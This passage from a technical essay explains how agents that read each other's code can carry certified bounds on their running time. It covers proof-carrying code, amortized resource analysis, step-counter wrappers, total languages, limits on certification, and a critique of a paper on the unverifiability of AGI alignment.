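Besides solving 3-SAT quickly, the counterexample would solve Circuit-SAT in time that is subexponential in the number of inputs, even for circuits with very many gates. The new algorithms do not achieve this through the usual translation from circuits to 3-SAT, which adds a variable for each gate. A circuit with n inputs and s gates becomes a formula with n + s variables, so the exponent in the running time becomes roughly (n + s)/√log(n + s). For large enough n, this is faster than trying all 2^n inputs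 if s is proportional to n, but far slower if s is n².

Strassle extends the refutation to every problem that can be solved by a nondeterministic Turing machine, which may follow many branches and accepts if any of them succeeds. The simulation is subexponential in the machine's running time, and a machine that picks an input and evaluates the circuit on it needs at least about s steps, so the bound again depends on the number of gates, s. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for graph problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural way to express connectedness takes about n log n variables, and this increase cancels the saving.

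So the refutation applies to circuit satisfiability (Circuit-SAT) measured in gates, but these arguments do not extend it to the version measured in inputs. The reverse implication holds because a 3-SAT formula with n variables is already a circuit with n inputs. A researcher who doubts that strong counterexamples to the Black-Box Hypothesis exist can still appeal to the apparent difficulty of Circuit-SAT in the stronger sense, measured in inputs.

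The new algorithms do not yet make it easier to predict an actual agent. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version in the main text searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix does so whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do anything else. The bound that Anthropic proved also helps only on impractically large inputs. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), it beats trying all assignments only when the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000, and beating the best existing algorithms requires even larger inputs.

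## How can an agent prove a bound on its own computation?

An opponent that plans to run an agent needs to know beforehand that the run will end and roughly how long it will take. The opponent can check whether the agent finishes within T steps on one input by running it for T steps. A bound that holds for inputs of every length is harder to establish, because there are infinitely many inputs to try.

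### Why the opponent can't work out the bound alone

Programmers can often tell how long a loop will take by reading it, but *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time. For polynomial time, *complexity of P-timeness* (Leivant, 2011) cites a theorem that Petr Hájek published in 1979.

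The proof turns the halting problem into a question about running time. Take any program M and input w, and write:

```
def R(x):
    run M on w for len(x) steps
    if M has halted:
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If M never halts on w, R takes about `len(x)` steps on every input. If M does halt, R loops forever on every input that is long enough. So R runs in polynomial time if and only if M never halts on w. Gajser arranges the simulation so that R takes exactly n + 1 steps on inputs of length n when M doesn't halt. The same argument shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program runs within the explicit bound of n + 1 steps.

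Even when a program is known to run in polynomial time, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given exponent is large enough. Suppose we change R so that it wastes n³ steps instead of looping forever. R then always finishes in polynomial time, but in quadratic time only if M never halts on w. Emanuele Viola proved a result of this kind, and Sidles adopts it in *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?* as the answer to the title's question.

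Every trustworthy scheme for certifying the bound n + 1 therefore leaves out some programs that keep to it, and the same is true of schemes for certifying that a program stops on every input.

Gajser shows that an algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine with several tapes (a simple mathematical model of a computer) keeps to a time bound T(n) exactly when T(n) is below n + 1 for some input length n. A machine that keeps to such a bound stops before it could read past the first n symbols. It therefore behaves the same way on all longer inputs that begin with those symbols, so testing finitely many inputs is enough. For example, we can check the bound "at most 5 steps" by trying all inputs of up to 5 symbols. But an agent that keeps to such a small bound can't read its opponent's code to the end.

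Slightly more can be verified about machines with a single tape. *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (Gajser, 2013) gives an algorithm that decides whether such a machine keeps to a stated linear bound Cn + D. The algorithm extends to all reasonable bounds that grow more slowly than n log n. One-tape machines this fast can do only what a device with a fixed amount of memory can do, so they can't, for instance, check whether their input consists of the same text twice. The test is also slow. For the bound 100n + 1, the paper describes a procedure that detects violations in time proportional to the 102nd power of the machine's number of states. Doubling the number of states multiplies that time by about 5 × 10^30.

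The person or system that wrote an agent is in a better position to prove a bound, because it usually knows why each loop ends. It can write down the reason and send it with the code.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, worked out how to do this for an operating system's kernel, the core program that has access to the whole machine. Users wanted to run small programs of their own inside the kernel, where a faulty program could overwrite anything. The method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

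1. The kernel's designer publishes a policy. It contains rules for turning any program into a logical formula, a set of axioms, and a precondition, which describes what the kernel guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The supplier applies the rules to the program, working backwards from the last instruction. The result is a single formula, the proof obligation. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the policy.
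3. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the machine code.
4. The kernel computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof really proves it. If so, the kernel runs the code without any further checks.

In Necula and Lee's first example, the kernel keeps a table whose entries each have a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word when this is allowed. The proof must show that, for every starting address and memory content consistent with the precondition, both parts are readable, and the data word is writable if the tag is not zero. Most of this follows from the precondition. The program reaches the tag by adding 8 to an address and then subtracting 8, so the proof also needs an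 arithmetic step to show that the result is the original address. The kernel took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof.

Changing the code on its way to the kernel almost always changes the formula, so the old proof no longer matches it. If the altered code still passes the check, it also obeys the policy. The kernel therefore needs neither a signature nor the identity of the program's author, which would be useful to an agent that meets opponents from unknown owners.

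The main experiment used four packet filters, which are short programs that decide whether an application should receive a given piece of network traffic. Necula and Lee measured them on a 175 MHz workstation:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 8 | 15 | 47 | 28 |
| Code and proof together (bytes) | 385 | 516 | 1,024 | 814 |
| Time to check (milliseconds) | 0.78 | 1.07 | 2.35 | 1.71 |
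| Memory to check (kilobytes) | 5.5 | 8.7 | 24.6 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A simple theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof, thousands of times longer than the kernel took to check it. The prover sometimes got stuck, and a programmer had to supply another fact about arithmetic. The checker was about five pages of C.

The policy for these filters also required every branch to jump forwards. A program that never jumps back executes each instruction at most once, so the longest filter stops within 47 steps. The kernel only has to check where each branch goes to certify this time bound.

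Most useful agents need loops. Necula's 1997 article *Proof-Carrying Code* certifies a program that uses a loop to add up the numbers in a list. For each loop, the program's supplier has to state an invariant, a claim that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. But the article's theorem guarantees only that the program reads valid memory and, if it stops, leaves a result of the right type, so a program that loops forever without accessing forbidden memory would pass.

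To certify time, the policy needs a step counter. Necula's textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, shows how to add a register that exists only in the proof and records what the program has done so far. The chapter uses it to enforce a rule that a program may not send data over the network after reading a local file. The same register could count instructions, with a policy that the count never exceeds T. For a loop that spends five instructions on each element of a list, the invariant would be that the number of steps taken so far plus five times the number of elements left is at most T. A program that meets this policy must stop. Necula mentions a similar proof, that an interrupt routine finishes within a given number of instructions, and notes that such fine timing is hard to enforce while the program runs.

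### Types and policies for running time

A function's type describes what kind of data it takes and returns, and a compiler can check the type without running the program. In *Resource Bound Certification* (Crary and Weirich, 2000), the type also limits how long the function may run, and the limit can depend on the function's arguments. Type checking is decidable, so the recipient's check always ends. The compiler produces certified programs automatically, but a programmer or a separate analysis has to supply the bounds.

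In the Mobile Resource Guarantees project, funded by the European Commission, researchers in Edinburgh and Munich built a complete system of this kind for programs that run on the Java virtual machine. The certificates were instructions that the recipient replayed in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues report in *Mobile Resource Guarantees* that the certificates were 22–32% of the size of the code. In *Proof-carrying Bytecode*, Gilmore and Prowse packed the proof and the unmodified program into an ordinary Java archive, so the recipient could check the proof after downloading and refuse to run the program if the check failed.

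A supplier usually doesn't know what limits each recipient will set, so *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies* (Aspinall and MacKenzie, 2006) uses two policies. The supplier proves a *guaranteed policy*, a formula in the sizes of the inputs. The recipient sets a *target policy*, a fixed limit and the largest inputs it will supply. In the paper's example, a program throws an n-sided die m times and counts the results. The guaranteed policy allows 16 + 42m + 9mn instructions, and the target policy allows 500 instructions for at most 3 throws of a die with at most 4 sides.

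The policy language contains only formulas that never decrease as the inputs grow, so the recipient can compare the two policies using only the largest permitted inputs. This gives 16 + 42 × 3 + 9 × 3 × 4 = 250, which is below 500. With up to 5 throws of a die with up to 10 sides, the result would be 676, and the recipient would refuse the program without looking at the proof. If the comparison succeeds, the recipient still has to check the proof of the formula.

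The proof check would matter here because the printed formula gives too low a bound. The program first builds a list of n cells, and the formula has no term for this step, although each cell takes about 20 instructions according to the article's own table. For one throw of a 100-sided die, the formula allows 958 instructions, but building the 100-cell list alone takes about 2,000. A reader could easily miss this mistake, but a sound checker would reject any proof of the formula.

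The bounds also don't guarantee that a program finishes. A program conforms to a policy if, whenever it finishes, it has used no more than the stated resources, so a program that never finishes conforms to every policy. The project used a separate logic to prove termination, and Aspinall and MacKenzie suggest an alternative, which is to monitor the program while it runs. An opponent that wants to predict an agent by running it needs the termination proof as well as the bound.

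A guaranteed policy can also refer to code that the supplier has never seen. If a program calls the recipient's random number function m times, its bound can contain m × F, where F is the amount of resources one call uses, and the recipient fills in F. An agent that runs its opponent once could have a bound of this form, such as 200 + 10 × T_B, where T_B is the opponent's certified budget. Aspinall and MacKenzie prohibit circular references between policies, because evaluating them might never end. If two agents each run the other, their bounds form such a circle, so neither agent gets a numerical bound.

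### Paying for steps in advance

Someone still has to find the bound, and in 2003 Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost introduced a method that does this automatically for many programs. *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann and Jost, 2022) surveys the dozens of articles that have extended it since.

The idea comes from a way of counting steps that Robert Tarjan described in 1985. Suppose an agent stores incoming messages in a list and occasionally empties it. Emptying the list might take 1,000 steps, but multiplying that worst case by the number of messages would greatly overstate the total, because the agent clears each message only once. We can instead count two steps for each message when it arrives, one for storing it and one saved as a credit for clearing it later. The saved credits always cover the steps needed to empty the list, so n messages take at most 2n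 steps.

Amortized resource analysis attaches such credits to data through types. A list might carry one credit per element, for example, and a function that takes the list apart can spend those credits. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Dependently-Typed AARA*, use the function `append`, which joins two lists, as their example. In Python-like notation:

```
def append(x, y):
    if x is empty:
        return y
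    else:
        head, tail = x
        return cons(head, append(tail, y))
```

Here `cons` puts an element at the front of a list. We want to bound the number of recursive calls, so each one costs 1 credit. Let each element of x carry p credits, each element of y carry q, and each element of the result carry r. The two branches of the code give two conditions:

- If x is empty, the elements of y become the elements of the result, so they need to carry enough credits: q ≥ r.
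- If x is not empty, taking off its first element releases p credits. These have to pay for the recursive call and for the r credits on the element that `cons` adds to the result: p ≥ 1 + r.

The tail of x still carries p credits per element, which is what the recursive call requires. The argument uses the bound for the recursive call to prove the bound for the whole function. This is not circular, because the function has to use a credit before each recursive call and a finite list has finitely many credits. For the same reason, the recursion must end.

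A linear programming solver, which finds the smallest numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, gives p = 1, q = 0 and r = 0. So `append` makes at most one recursive call for each element of x, and the length of y doesn't affect this bound. If x has three elements, the function starts with three credits and has none left when it reaches the end of x.

For this function, the certificate can consist of the three numbers. The recipient derives the two inequalities from the code, puts in the numbers and gets 0 ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ 1, which are both true. If the owner had claimed that `append` makes no recursive calls, with p = 0, the second inequality would be 0 ≥ 1 and the recipient would reject the certificate. In the general case, according to Hoffmann and Jost, the tree of typing rules that the analysis builds is itself a proof of the bound, and a checker can verify it efficiently.

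Suppose each call takes at most 20 machine steps, not counting any further calls it makes. `append` then takes at most 20 × (|x| + 1) steps, where |x| is the length of x and the 1 counts the first call. If x is an opponent's source code with 10,000 characters, the bound is 200,020 steps.

The credits on the result matter when another function uses it. In `append(append(x, y), z)`, the outer call needs one credit for each element of the list the inner call returns, so r must be 1 for the inner call. This makes q = 1 and p = 2. The total is 2|x| + |y|, since the program goes through x twice and y once.

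The same rules give bounds on other resources if we change how much each operation counts for. To bound memory, we count each new list cell and ignore calls. In the survey's rules for stack space, storing an intermediate value can use one unit that the program gets back later. The original method found only linear bounds, but later versions also find polynomial and exponential ones. If the solver finds no solution, the program may still have a bound, but this analysis can't prove it.

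Credits cause difficulties when a program uses the same data twice. In many languages, a program can give `append` only its first list, x, and get back a function that stores x and takes the second list, y. If x carries one credit per element, the first call to this function uses them all and leaves none for a second call. Earlier systems therefore fixed in the type how many times a program could call such a function, and two calls required two credits per element. Xu and Wang separate the credits from the data. In their system, the type of `append` specifies that creating the new function requires no credits and that each call to it requires as many credits as x has elements. An agent that stores its opponent's code and uses it several times would need a similar type. The drawback is that types now contain small programs, such as one that computes the length of a list, and these programs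 must also be guaranteed to stop.

### Stopping a program from outside

Enforced bounds, such as timeouts and gas (Ethereum's fee for computation), work for any program and require no proof from its owner.

A timeout can change the agent's move, so to predict that move an opponent needs the time limit as well as the code. If the limit is in seconds, even an opponent that has the limit and runs the agent could predict the wrong move, because the same program may finish in time on one machine but not on another. A limit on steps at least gives the same result on every machine.

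A step counter in the agent's own code gives it a certified bound, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach its intended answer before the counter runs out and it returns a default move. A proof like the one for `append` can show before the run begins that the counter will never run out, so the opponent can ignore the default move.

When a transaction runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes its effects but keeps the fee. Hoffmann and Jost list smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, among the applications of their method. A programmer can use an analysis to find out in advance how much gas is enough for a contract.

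Linux's eBPF verifier checks kernel extensions before they run, unlike a timeout. But it receives no proof with the program, as the kernel in proof-carrying code does, so it has to establish safety itself. This is easier for suppliers when the verifier succeeds. If it rejects a safe program, the supplier cannot send a proof and has to rewrite the program until the verifier accepts it.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) proposes instead that programmers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The proposal treats termination as unsuitable for analysis in advance and leaves it to a small support system while the extension runs. This may be the better choice for an operating system, which mainly must regain control of the processor, but it gives less information to an opponent trying to predict an agent's move, because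 termination is not proved beforehand.

Checking a program as it runs also slows it down. Necula and Lee compared their filters with those of the BSD Packet Filter, an older system that interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses at run time. The BSD filters were about ten times slower. Filter 4 had to process 1,200 packets, roughly a second of traffic on the network they measured, before the time saved made up for the time spent checking its proof. An opponent that runs an agent only once would hardly benefit from this saving, so a certificate is useful to it mainly for what it learns before running the agent.

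In Aspinall and MacKenzie's scheme, a recipient can accept proofs for some limits and monitor the others while the program runs. Monitoring can track actual use more accurately than a worst-case bound, but it slows the program down and requires a plan for what to do when a resource runs out.

### What the recipient still has to trust

The recipient has to trust its own checker, but not the agent's owner or the tool that found the proof. A checker written in five pages of C is short enough for a careful programmer to read or rewrite. The Mobile Resource Guarantees project needed a much larger program, a full copy of Isabelle, on the recipient's machine. The project reduced the risk by proving inside Isabelle that its rules for reasoning about resources are correct. The recipient then has to trust only Isabelle and the description of how programs execute and how much of each resource each operation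 uses.

The check also needs a time limit, because a hostile owner could send a proof that is very slow to check. In the general proof language that Necula started from, checking can take exponential time in the worst case. His 1997 article uses a smaller language without the step that causes this. Proofs can also grow quickly. In the simplest encoding, a proof that joins n copies of a formula with "and" may repeat the formula up to n²/2 times. Necula's textbook chapter solves this by leaving out parts that the checker can recover from the proof obligation. A recipient that still runs out of time can reject the certificate.

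Both sides also have to agree on what counts as a step. Aspinall and MacKenzie's cost table counts reading a variable as one instruction, reading a field of an object as two and creating an object as three. They leave experiments to calibrate their cost model to future work. If an operation takes more computation than its entry in the table, every bound that uses that entry can be too low.

A bound in seconds is even harder to give. The same 47 instructions can take very different times depending on whether their data is already in a cache. Necula and Lee deliberately left caches, timing and interrupts out of their processor model because a complete model would be too complex to trust. Sannella and colleagues found execution time much harder to model than memory use on the Java virtual machine, so a follow-up project moved to lower-level code.

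If the opponent predicts an agent by running it in an interpreter on the opponent's own machine, it needs the number of steps and the time each step takes, which it can measure there. The agent's hardware then matters only if the agent has to move by a deadline. A separate problem is confirming that the agent that plays is the one whose code the opponent checked. For this, some systems use attestation, a signed report from the hardware about which program it is running.

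### The cost of writing proofs

Necula and Lee called automating proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. AI systems have now made at least some kinds of proof easier to generate. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes a proof about a blockchain that accepts transactions before it executes them. The proof shows that the sender of every accepted transaction will be able to pay at least the gas fee when the transaction runs. If a sender could not pay, execution of the whole block would abort.

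The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when engineers wrote it by hand because AI agents were not yet much help. In 2026, Category Labs estimated that agents could write more than 95% of it and that the work would take less than one person-week, but the company did not repeat the work to test this estimate. The proof is about a mathematical model of the system, so someone also has to check that the running code matches the model. It guarantees that senders can pay for their computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the computation ends within a given number of steps. Proofs that a program never crashes or never reads forbidden memory don't limit its running time either.

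Anthropic's Lean proof about its 3-SAT algorithm includes a bound on running time, so computers can check bounds for quite sophisticated algorithms. But this proof does not give a useful bound for the inputs at hand, which an opponent needs in order to run an agent.

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* proposes proof-carrying code as a way for AI agents to share code safely with each other. The method suits AI-written proofs because an unreliable prover can do no harm if the checker is sound. A failed attempt takes up the supplier's time, but the recipient never has to rely on it.

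However, the checker can't determine whether the owner has proved the right statement. For example, a prover asked to show that an agent uses at most 500 instructions could give a valid proof in the Mobile Resource Guarantees logic even if the agent never stops.

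## What can certified agents no longer do?

Any agent can have a certified time limit if its owner accepts that it will sometimes run out of time and play a fixed move instead. The owner puts the agent inside a small program that runs it one step at a time and counts:

```
def wrapped(opp_source):
    state = start(agent, opp_source)
    for i in range(T):
        state = next_step(state)
        if state.finished:
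            return state.move
    return D
```

The loop runs at most T times, so the program stops within about cT steps, where c is the number of steps needed to run one step of the agent and update the counter. The same proof works for every agent, and writing it doesn't require understanding the agent. The owner gives up every answer the agent would have reached after step T.

The earlier agent applies the Collatz rule to the length of its opponent's code and cooperates once it reaches 1. The wrapped version defects if it hasn't reached 1 after T applications of the rule, or rounds. With T = 100, it cooperates with an opponent of 26 characters, which takes 10 rounds, and with one of 28 characters, which takes 18. But an opponent of 27 characters takes 111 rounds, so the wrapped agent defects where the original would have cooperated. With T = 524, the two agents play the same move against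 every opponent of up to a million characters, because the slowest starting number in that range, 837,799, takes 524 rounds. The wrapped agent has a trivial certificate, even though nobody can prove that the original always stops.

This works because people have already run every case up to a million. If an agent searches for something with no known end, such as a proof or a whole-number solution to an equation, its owner doesn't know how many steps the search could need. Pérez-Acle's search for a square of at least one million succeeds at step 1,001. With T = 1,000 it would return the default, and nothing in the first 1,000 steps indicates that one more would have been enough. A larger T lets more searches finish, but an opponent that needs ten steps to run one of the agent's may then need up to 10T steps to predict it.

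The choice of default move also matters. Suppose an agent runs its opponent and copies the opponent's move, but plays C if its budget T runs out first. An owner who knows T can add a delay to a defecting opponent so that the agent runs out of budget and cooperates. The opponent then scores 3 and the agent scores -1. If the default is D, the delay doesn't work, but the agent also defects against slow opponents that would have cooperated.

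### Languages in which every program stops

A programming language can also build the limit into every loop. In the Loop language, which Meyer and Ritchie analysed in the 1960s, a program can set a variable to zero, copy it, add one to it, or repeat a block of instructions a number of times that is fixed before the block starts. Every Loop program therefore stops, and Meyer and Ritchie showed that its length and the depth of its nested loops essentially determine a bound on its running time.

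Such a bound can be useless in practice. Here is a program with two nested loops, in Python:

```
y = 1
for i in range(x):
    for j in range(y):
        y = y + 1
```

Python evaluates `range(y)` once, when the inner loop starts, so each pass of the outer loop doubles y, and the result is 2^x. A third loop around these two can feed each result back in as the next x. Starting from 1, five rounds give 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits. It is clear from the code that the program stops, but no computer could run it to the end.

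Loop programs compute exactly the *primitive recursive* functions, which include most of the computable functions that mathematicians study, according to the encyclopedia article *Primitive recursive*. A function is primitive recursive if some program computes it within a primitive recursive time bound. Bounds of 2^n and 2^(2^n) both qualify, so any computable function that Loop programs cannot compute must be extraordinarily slow to compute.

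Loop is a simple example of a *total language*, one in which every program stops on every input. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed total languages for everyday programming. Turner's types separate data, which is always finite, from codata, which may be infinite. An endless series of moves in a repeated game would be codata, so an agent written in such a language could play forever and still be guaranteed to produce each move.

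### The missing interpreter

An interpreter takes a program's code and an input and returns the program's output. Suppose a total language had an interpreter, `run`, written in the language itself. Then we could also write this program in it:

```
def evil(p):
    return run(p, p) + 1
```

Let e be the code of `evil`. `run(e, e)` is the output of `evil` on e, so `evil(e)` equals `evil(e) + 1`. No number is one more than itself, and `evil(e)` has to be a number because every program in the language stops. So the language has no such interpreter. In Python the same definition causes no contradiction, because `evil(e)` calls itself forever and never returns anything. (The name comes from Conor McBride's version of the proof, in which the program has code number 666.)

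If every agent in a game must be written in one total language, no agent in the game can run every other agent to the end. A more expressive total language doesn't help, because the same limit applies to it. A predictor written in an unrestricted language can run them all, but it is outside that class of agents and has no certificate of this kind.

The loss is smaller if each opponent states its limit as a number. A Loop program can contain `run(p, x, T)`, which runs p on input x for at most T steps. No Loop program can compute a large enough T from the code of an arbitrary Loop program, because combining that computation with `run` would give the full interpreter that we have just ruled out. If an opponent's certificate contains T, the agent can use that number instead of computing it.

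The proof assumes that code is ordinary data, such as a number or a string, which people who quote the result often omit. In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg published an interpreter for a total language, System Fω, written in System Fω. In their interpreter, the type of a piece of code records the type of the program it represents, and `run(p, p)` does not pass the type checker. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, found that their conditions for a self-interpreter can be met in practically any total language with numbers and pairs. Bauer considered this an abuse of the definition and asked for a better one. The proof applies to agents that receive each other's source code as text, because text is ordinary data.

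A total program can still describe an unlimited computation. McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* represents a general recursive function as a total program that specifies which recursive calls to make but not how to execute them. Whoever runs the description decides how long to run it. If an operator stops the run after an hour, that limit is an enforced bound, since the certificate covers only the description.

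### Keeping the function and losing the program

A language can express every function in a class and still exclude fast programs for some of them. Suppose an agent needs the smaller of two numbers, x and y. With a `while` loop it can subtract one from both until either reaches zero, which takes three rounds for 1,000,000 and 3. A Loop program can't be this fast on all inputs. Before its first loop whose length depends on the input, it executes only a fixed number of instructions, too few to determine which number is smaller in general. The length of that loop must therefore be set to about x or about y. Using x takes about a million rounds when x is 1,000,000 and y is 3, and using y is equally slow when the numbers are swapped. Loïc Colson proved a theorem of this kind about primitive recursive programs.

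A better language avoids this particular loss. When computing the smaller of two numbers, letting a `for` loop exit early is enough to avoid it. Andary, Patrou and Valarcher (2010) prove in *A representation theorem for primitive recursive algorithms* that there is a language that computes only primitive recursive functions but can express every algorithm with primitive recursive running time, without making it slower in order of magnitude.

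Primitive recursive bounds are far too loose for an opponent that wants to run the agent, so researchers have also looked for languages that guarantee polynomial time. In *implicit complexity*, the rules of the language keep programs within a complexity class without explicit time limits. In the best-known system, which Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook published in 1992, each function has *normal* inputs, which may control a recursion, and *safe* inputs, which may not. The result of a recursive call may be used only as a safe input.

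The function `cat(x; y)` joins two strings by recursion on x, with the normal input before the semicolon and the safe one after it. `cat(x; x)` doubles the length of x, which is allowed. To build an exponentially long string, a program would have to double the result of each recursive call. That would put the result in the normal position of `cat`, which the rule forbids. Bellantoni and Cook proved that the functions definable from normal inputs under these rules are exactly those computable in polynomial time.

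The same rule excludes insertion sort, which sorts everything after the first element of a list and then inserts the first element in the right place. To insert it, the program has to recurse over a list that a recursive call returned. The rule forbids this, even though insertion sort needs at most 499,500 comparisons for a thousand elements and never builds a list longer than its input. Martin Hofmann later designed type rules that accept insertion sort.

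Some other program in Bellantoni and Cook's system does sort lists, because sorting takes polynomial time. But the general proof that such a program exists constructs one that a programmer would not want to write. That program again uses the step counter, this time to simulate a machine that computes the function for a polynomial number of steps.

A restriction on which functions a language can compute may also fail to limit how long its programs run. Jones (2001), in *The expressive power of higher-order types or, life without CONS*, studied programs that can take lists apart but cannot build new ones. Without functions as inputs, such programs solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that are solvable in polynomial time. Yet this one is very slow:

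```
def f(x):
    if x is empty:
        return True
    return f(tail(x)) and f(tail(x))
```

On a list of 50 elements, `f` makes about 2 × 10^15 calls, which would take 26 days at a billion calls a second. An interpreter that remembers earlier results makes only 51 calls. An opponent that runs the code as written needs a bound on that program, and a bound on the best program for the same function doesn't help.

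### How much longer programs can become

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that restricted languages can make programs longer by more than any computable amount. In his blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), Robert Harper recommends the theorem because the debate about total languages is otherwise mostly opinion.

A short version of the argument uses programs that take a number and output a move. Choose a huge number N, and write this in an unrestricted language:

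```
def Short(n):
    progs = all restricted programs of up to N characters
    if n < len(progs):
        return opposite(run(progs[n], n))
    return C
```

Short always stops, because every restricted program does. On input n it outputs the opposite of what program number n outputs, so no restricted program of up to N characters computes the same function. A longer restricted program can, by storing Short's moves for the listed programs in a finite table and outputting C on all later inputs. Short consists of an interpreter for the restricted language, a few more lines and the number N, which we can write as `10**100`. So Short might fit on a few pages, while the shortest restricted program for the same function has more than 10^100 characters. We can replace 10^100 with any computable function of Short's length, however fast it grows.

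This limit also applies to programs certified by proofs. If we count each program and its accepted proof as one restricted program, the same argument gives a function whose shortest certified program, including the proof, has more than N characters.

An agent with a deadline loses very little here, though. Running Short inside the step counter with T = 10^18 gives a Loop program of roughly the same length as Short, with the same answer on every input where Short finishes within 10^18 steps. The enormous table is needed only to give the right answer on inputs where Short takes longer than anyone could wait.

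### A program that each rulebook omits

Whatever evidence a gatekeeper accepts, some programs that obey the rule will lack it. Pérez-Acle's Proposition 3.10 gives the approximate size of the smallest such program. A checker and the certificates it accepts form a *rulebook*, which is sound if it never certifies a program that breaks the rule. For every sound rulebook whose checker is n bits long, there is a program of n bits plus a constant that obeys the rule but has no certificate.

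When a rule forbids an operation, the omitted program is the one described earlier, which searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never certify this program. Its text is the checker plus a fixed wrapper, which explains its length.

For the rule "stops on every input", the search itself has to be finite:

```
def q(n):
    for c in range(n + 1):
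        if check(q.source, c):
            loop forever
    return 0
```

Here the certificates are numbered, and `check` always stops. If certificate number c passed, q would loop forever on every input from c upwards, and the rulebook would have certified a program that doesn't always stop. So no certificate passes, and q always returns 0. (Pérez-Acle's own proof for this rule has a slip, since its program searches through all certificates without limit and so never returns. Stopping the search at n repairs it.)

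Anyone who trusts the checker can follow this argument and conclude that q stops. They can also write a new rulebook that accepts q, but it will omit another program that stops, just as the old one omitted q.

Leaving out q loses no function, because q computes the same function as `return 0`, which any reasonable checker accepts. But some functions are lost. Given n, a program can go through all pairs of programs and certificates, find the n-th program certified to stop on every input, run it on n and add one to the result. If the checker is sound, this program also always stops, and no certified program computes its function, by the same argument as for `evil`.

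### Admitting enough programs

A gatekeeper doesn't have to recognise every program that obeys the rule. Pérez-Acle's remedy is to decide which programs the gatekeeper *must* admit, then look for a checkable list that contains all of those and none that break the rule. It may contain any of the remaining programs or leave them out. If O is the set of programs that must be admitted, A the list and P the set of programs that obey the rule, the condition is

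O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when some decidable set A satisfies the condition. If the gatekeeper may leave programs waiting forever, A only needs to be confirmable. In Pérez-Acle's smallest example, O contains the two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. The gatekeeper can recognise these from their text, so A can be O. At the other extreme, if O contains every program that never performs a forbidden operation, A would have to equal P, and no suitable list exists.

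Crude lists leave out many safe machines. Pérez-Acle measured this on all machines of a very simple kind with three, four and five states. A list of the machines that contain no forbidden operation covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For secrecy, a ban on publishing anything covered 35.3% of the safe machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. A ban on cycles was exact for the rule that a machine must eventually answer, because these machines have no memory apart from their state, so a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever. In programs with variables, most loops end, so the same ban would exclude many harmless programs.

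More careful methods did better on the 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, and they made no mistakes. They certified 98.2% of all the programs as safe. Among the programs with a known status, they certified 42.6% as keeping the secret.

In a game between agents, A could be the set of programs that begin with a standard step counter, which an opponent can check for by comparing text. A leaves out nearly all programs that stop, but it excludes no owner, since every owner can wrap an agent in the counter before submitting it. What O should contain then depends on which answers owners need within T steps.

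### Do guarantees and generality conflict?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is much more pessimistic in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concluding that a system's safety can be certified permanently only once the system has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. The rule must depend only on what the program computes and must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita then uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it and its successor have the same safety status, safe or unsafe.

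A system that keeps changing can still have a certificate. Suppose "safe" means that a program stops on every input, and a system replaces itself by the following rule. The new version first runs the old version on input 0. If the answer is 0, the new version loops forever. Otherwise it runs the old version on the current input and adds one to the answer. This rule turns `return 0`, which is safe, into a program that never stops, so the theorem applies, and no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether all its versions will be safe. But if the system starts as `return 1`, its successors behave like `return 2`, `return 3` and so on. A short proof by induction shows that every version is safe, and the owner can give that proof to the system's opponents even though the system never stops changing.

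Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a changing system can pass every check while breaking the rule at every stage. The verifiers in this theorem check only the system's behavior on a finite set of inputs. A proof checker, by contrast, can check a proof that `append` makes at most one recursive call per element of its first list without running `append`, and that proof covers lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita's definition of generality also settles much of the question in advance. It requires a general system to be capable of unrestricted self-modification, so a system that makes only changes it can prove safe is narrow by definition. Gumbau Mezquita also treats a system as Turing-complete once it can multiply whole numbers repeatedly, but loop programs can do that and are not Turing-complete, because they always stop.

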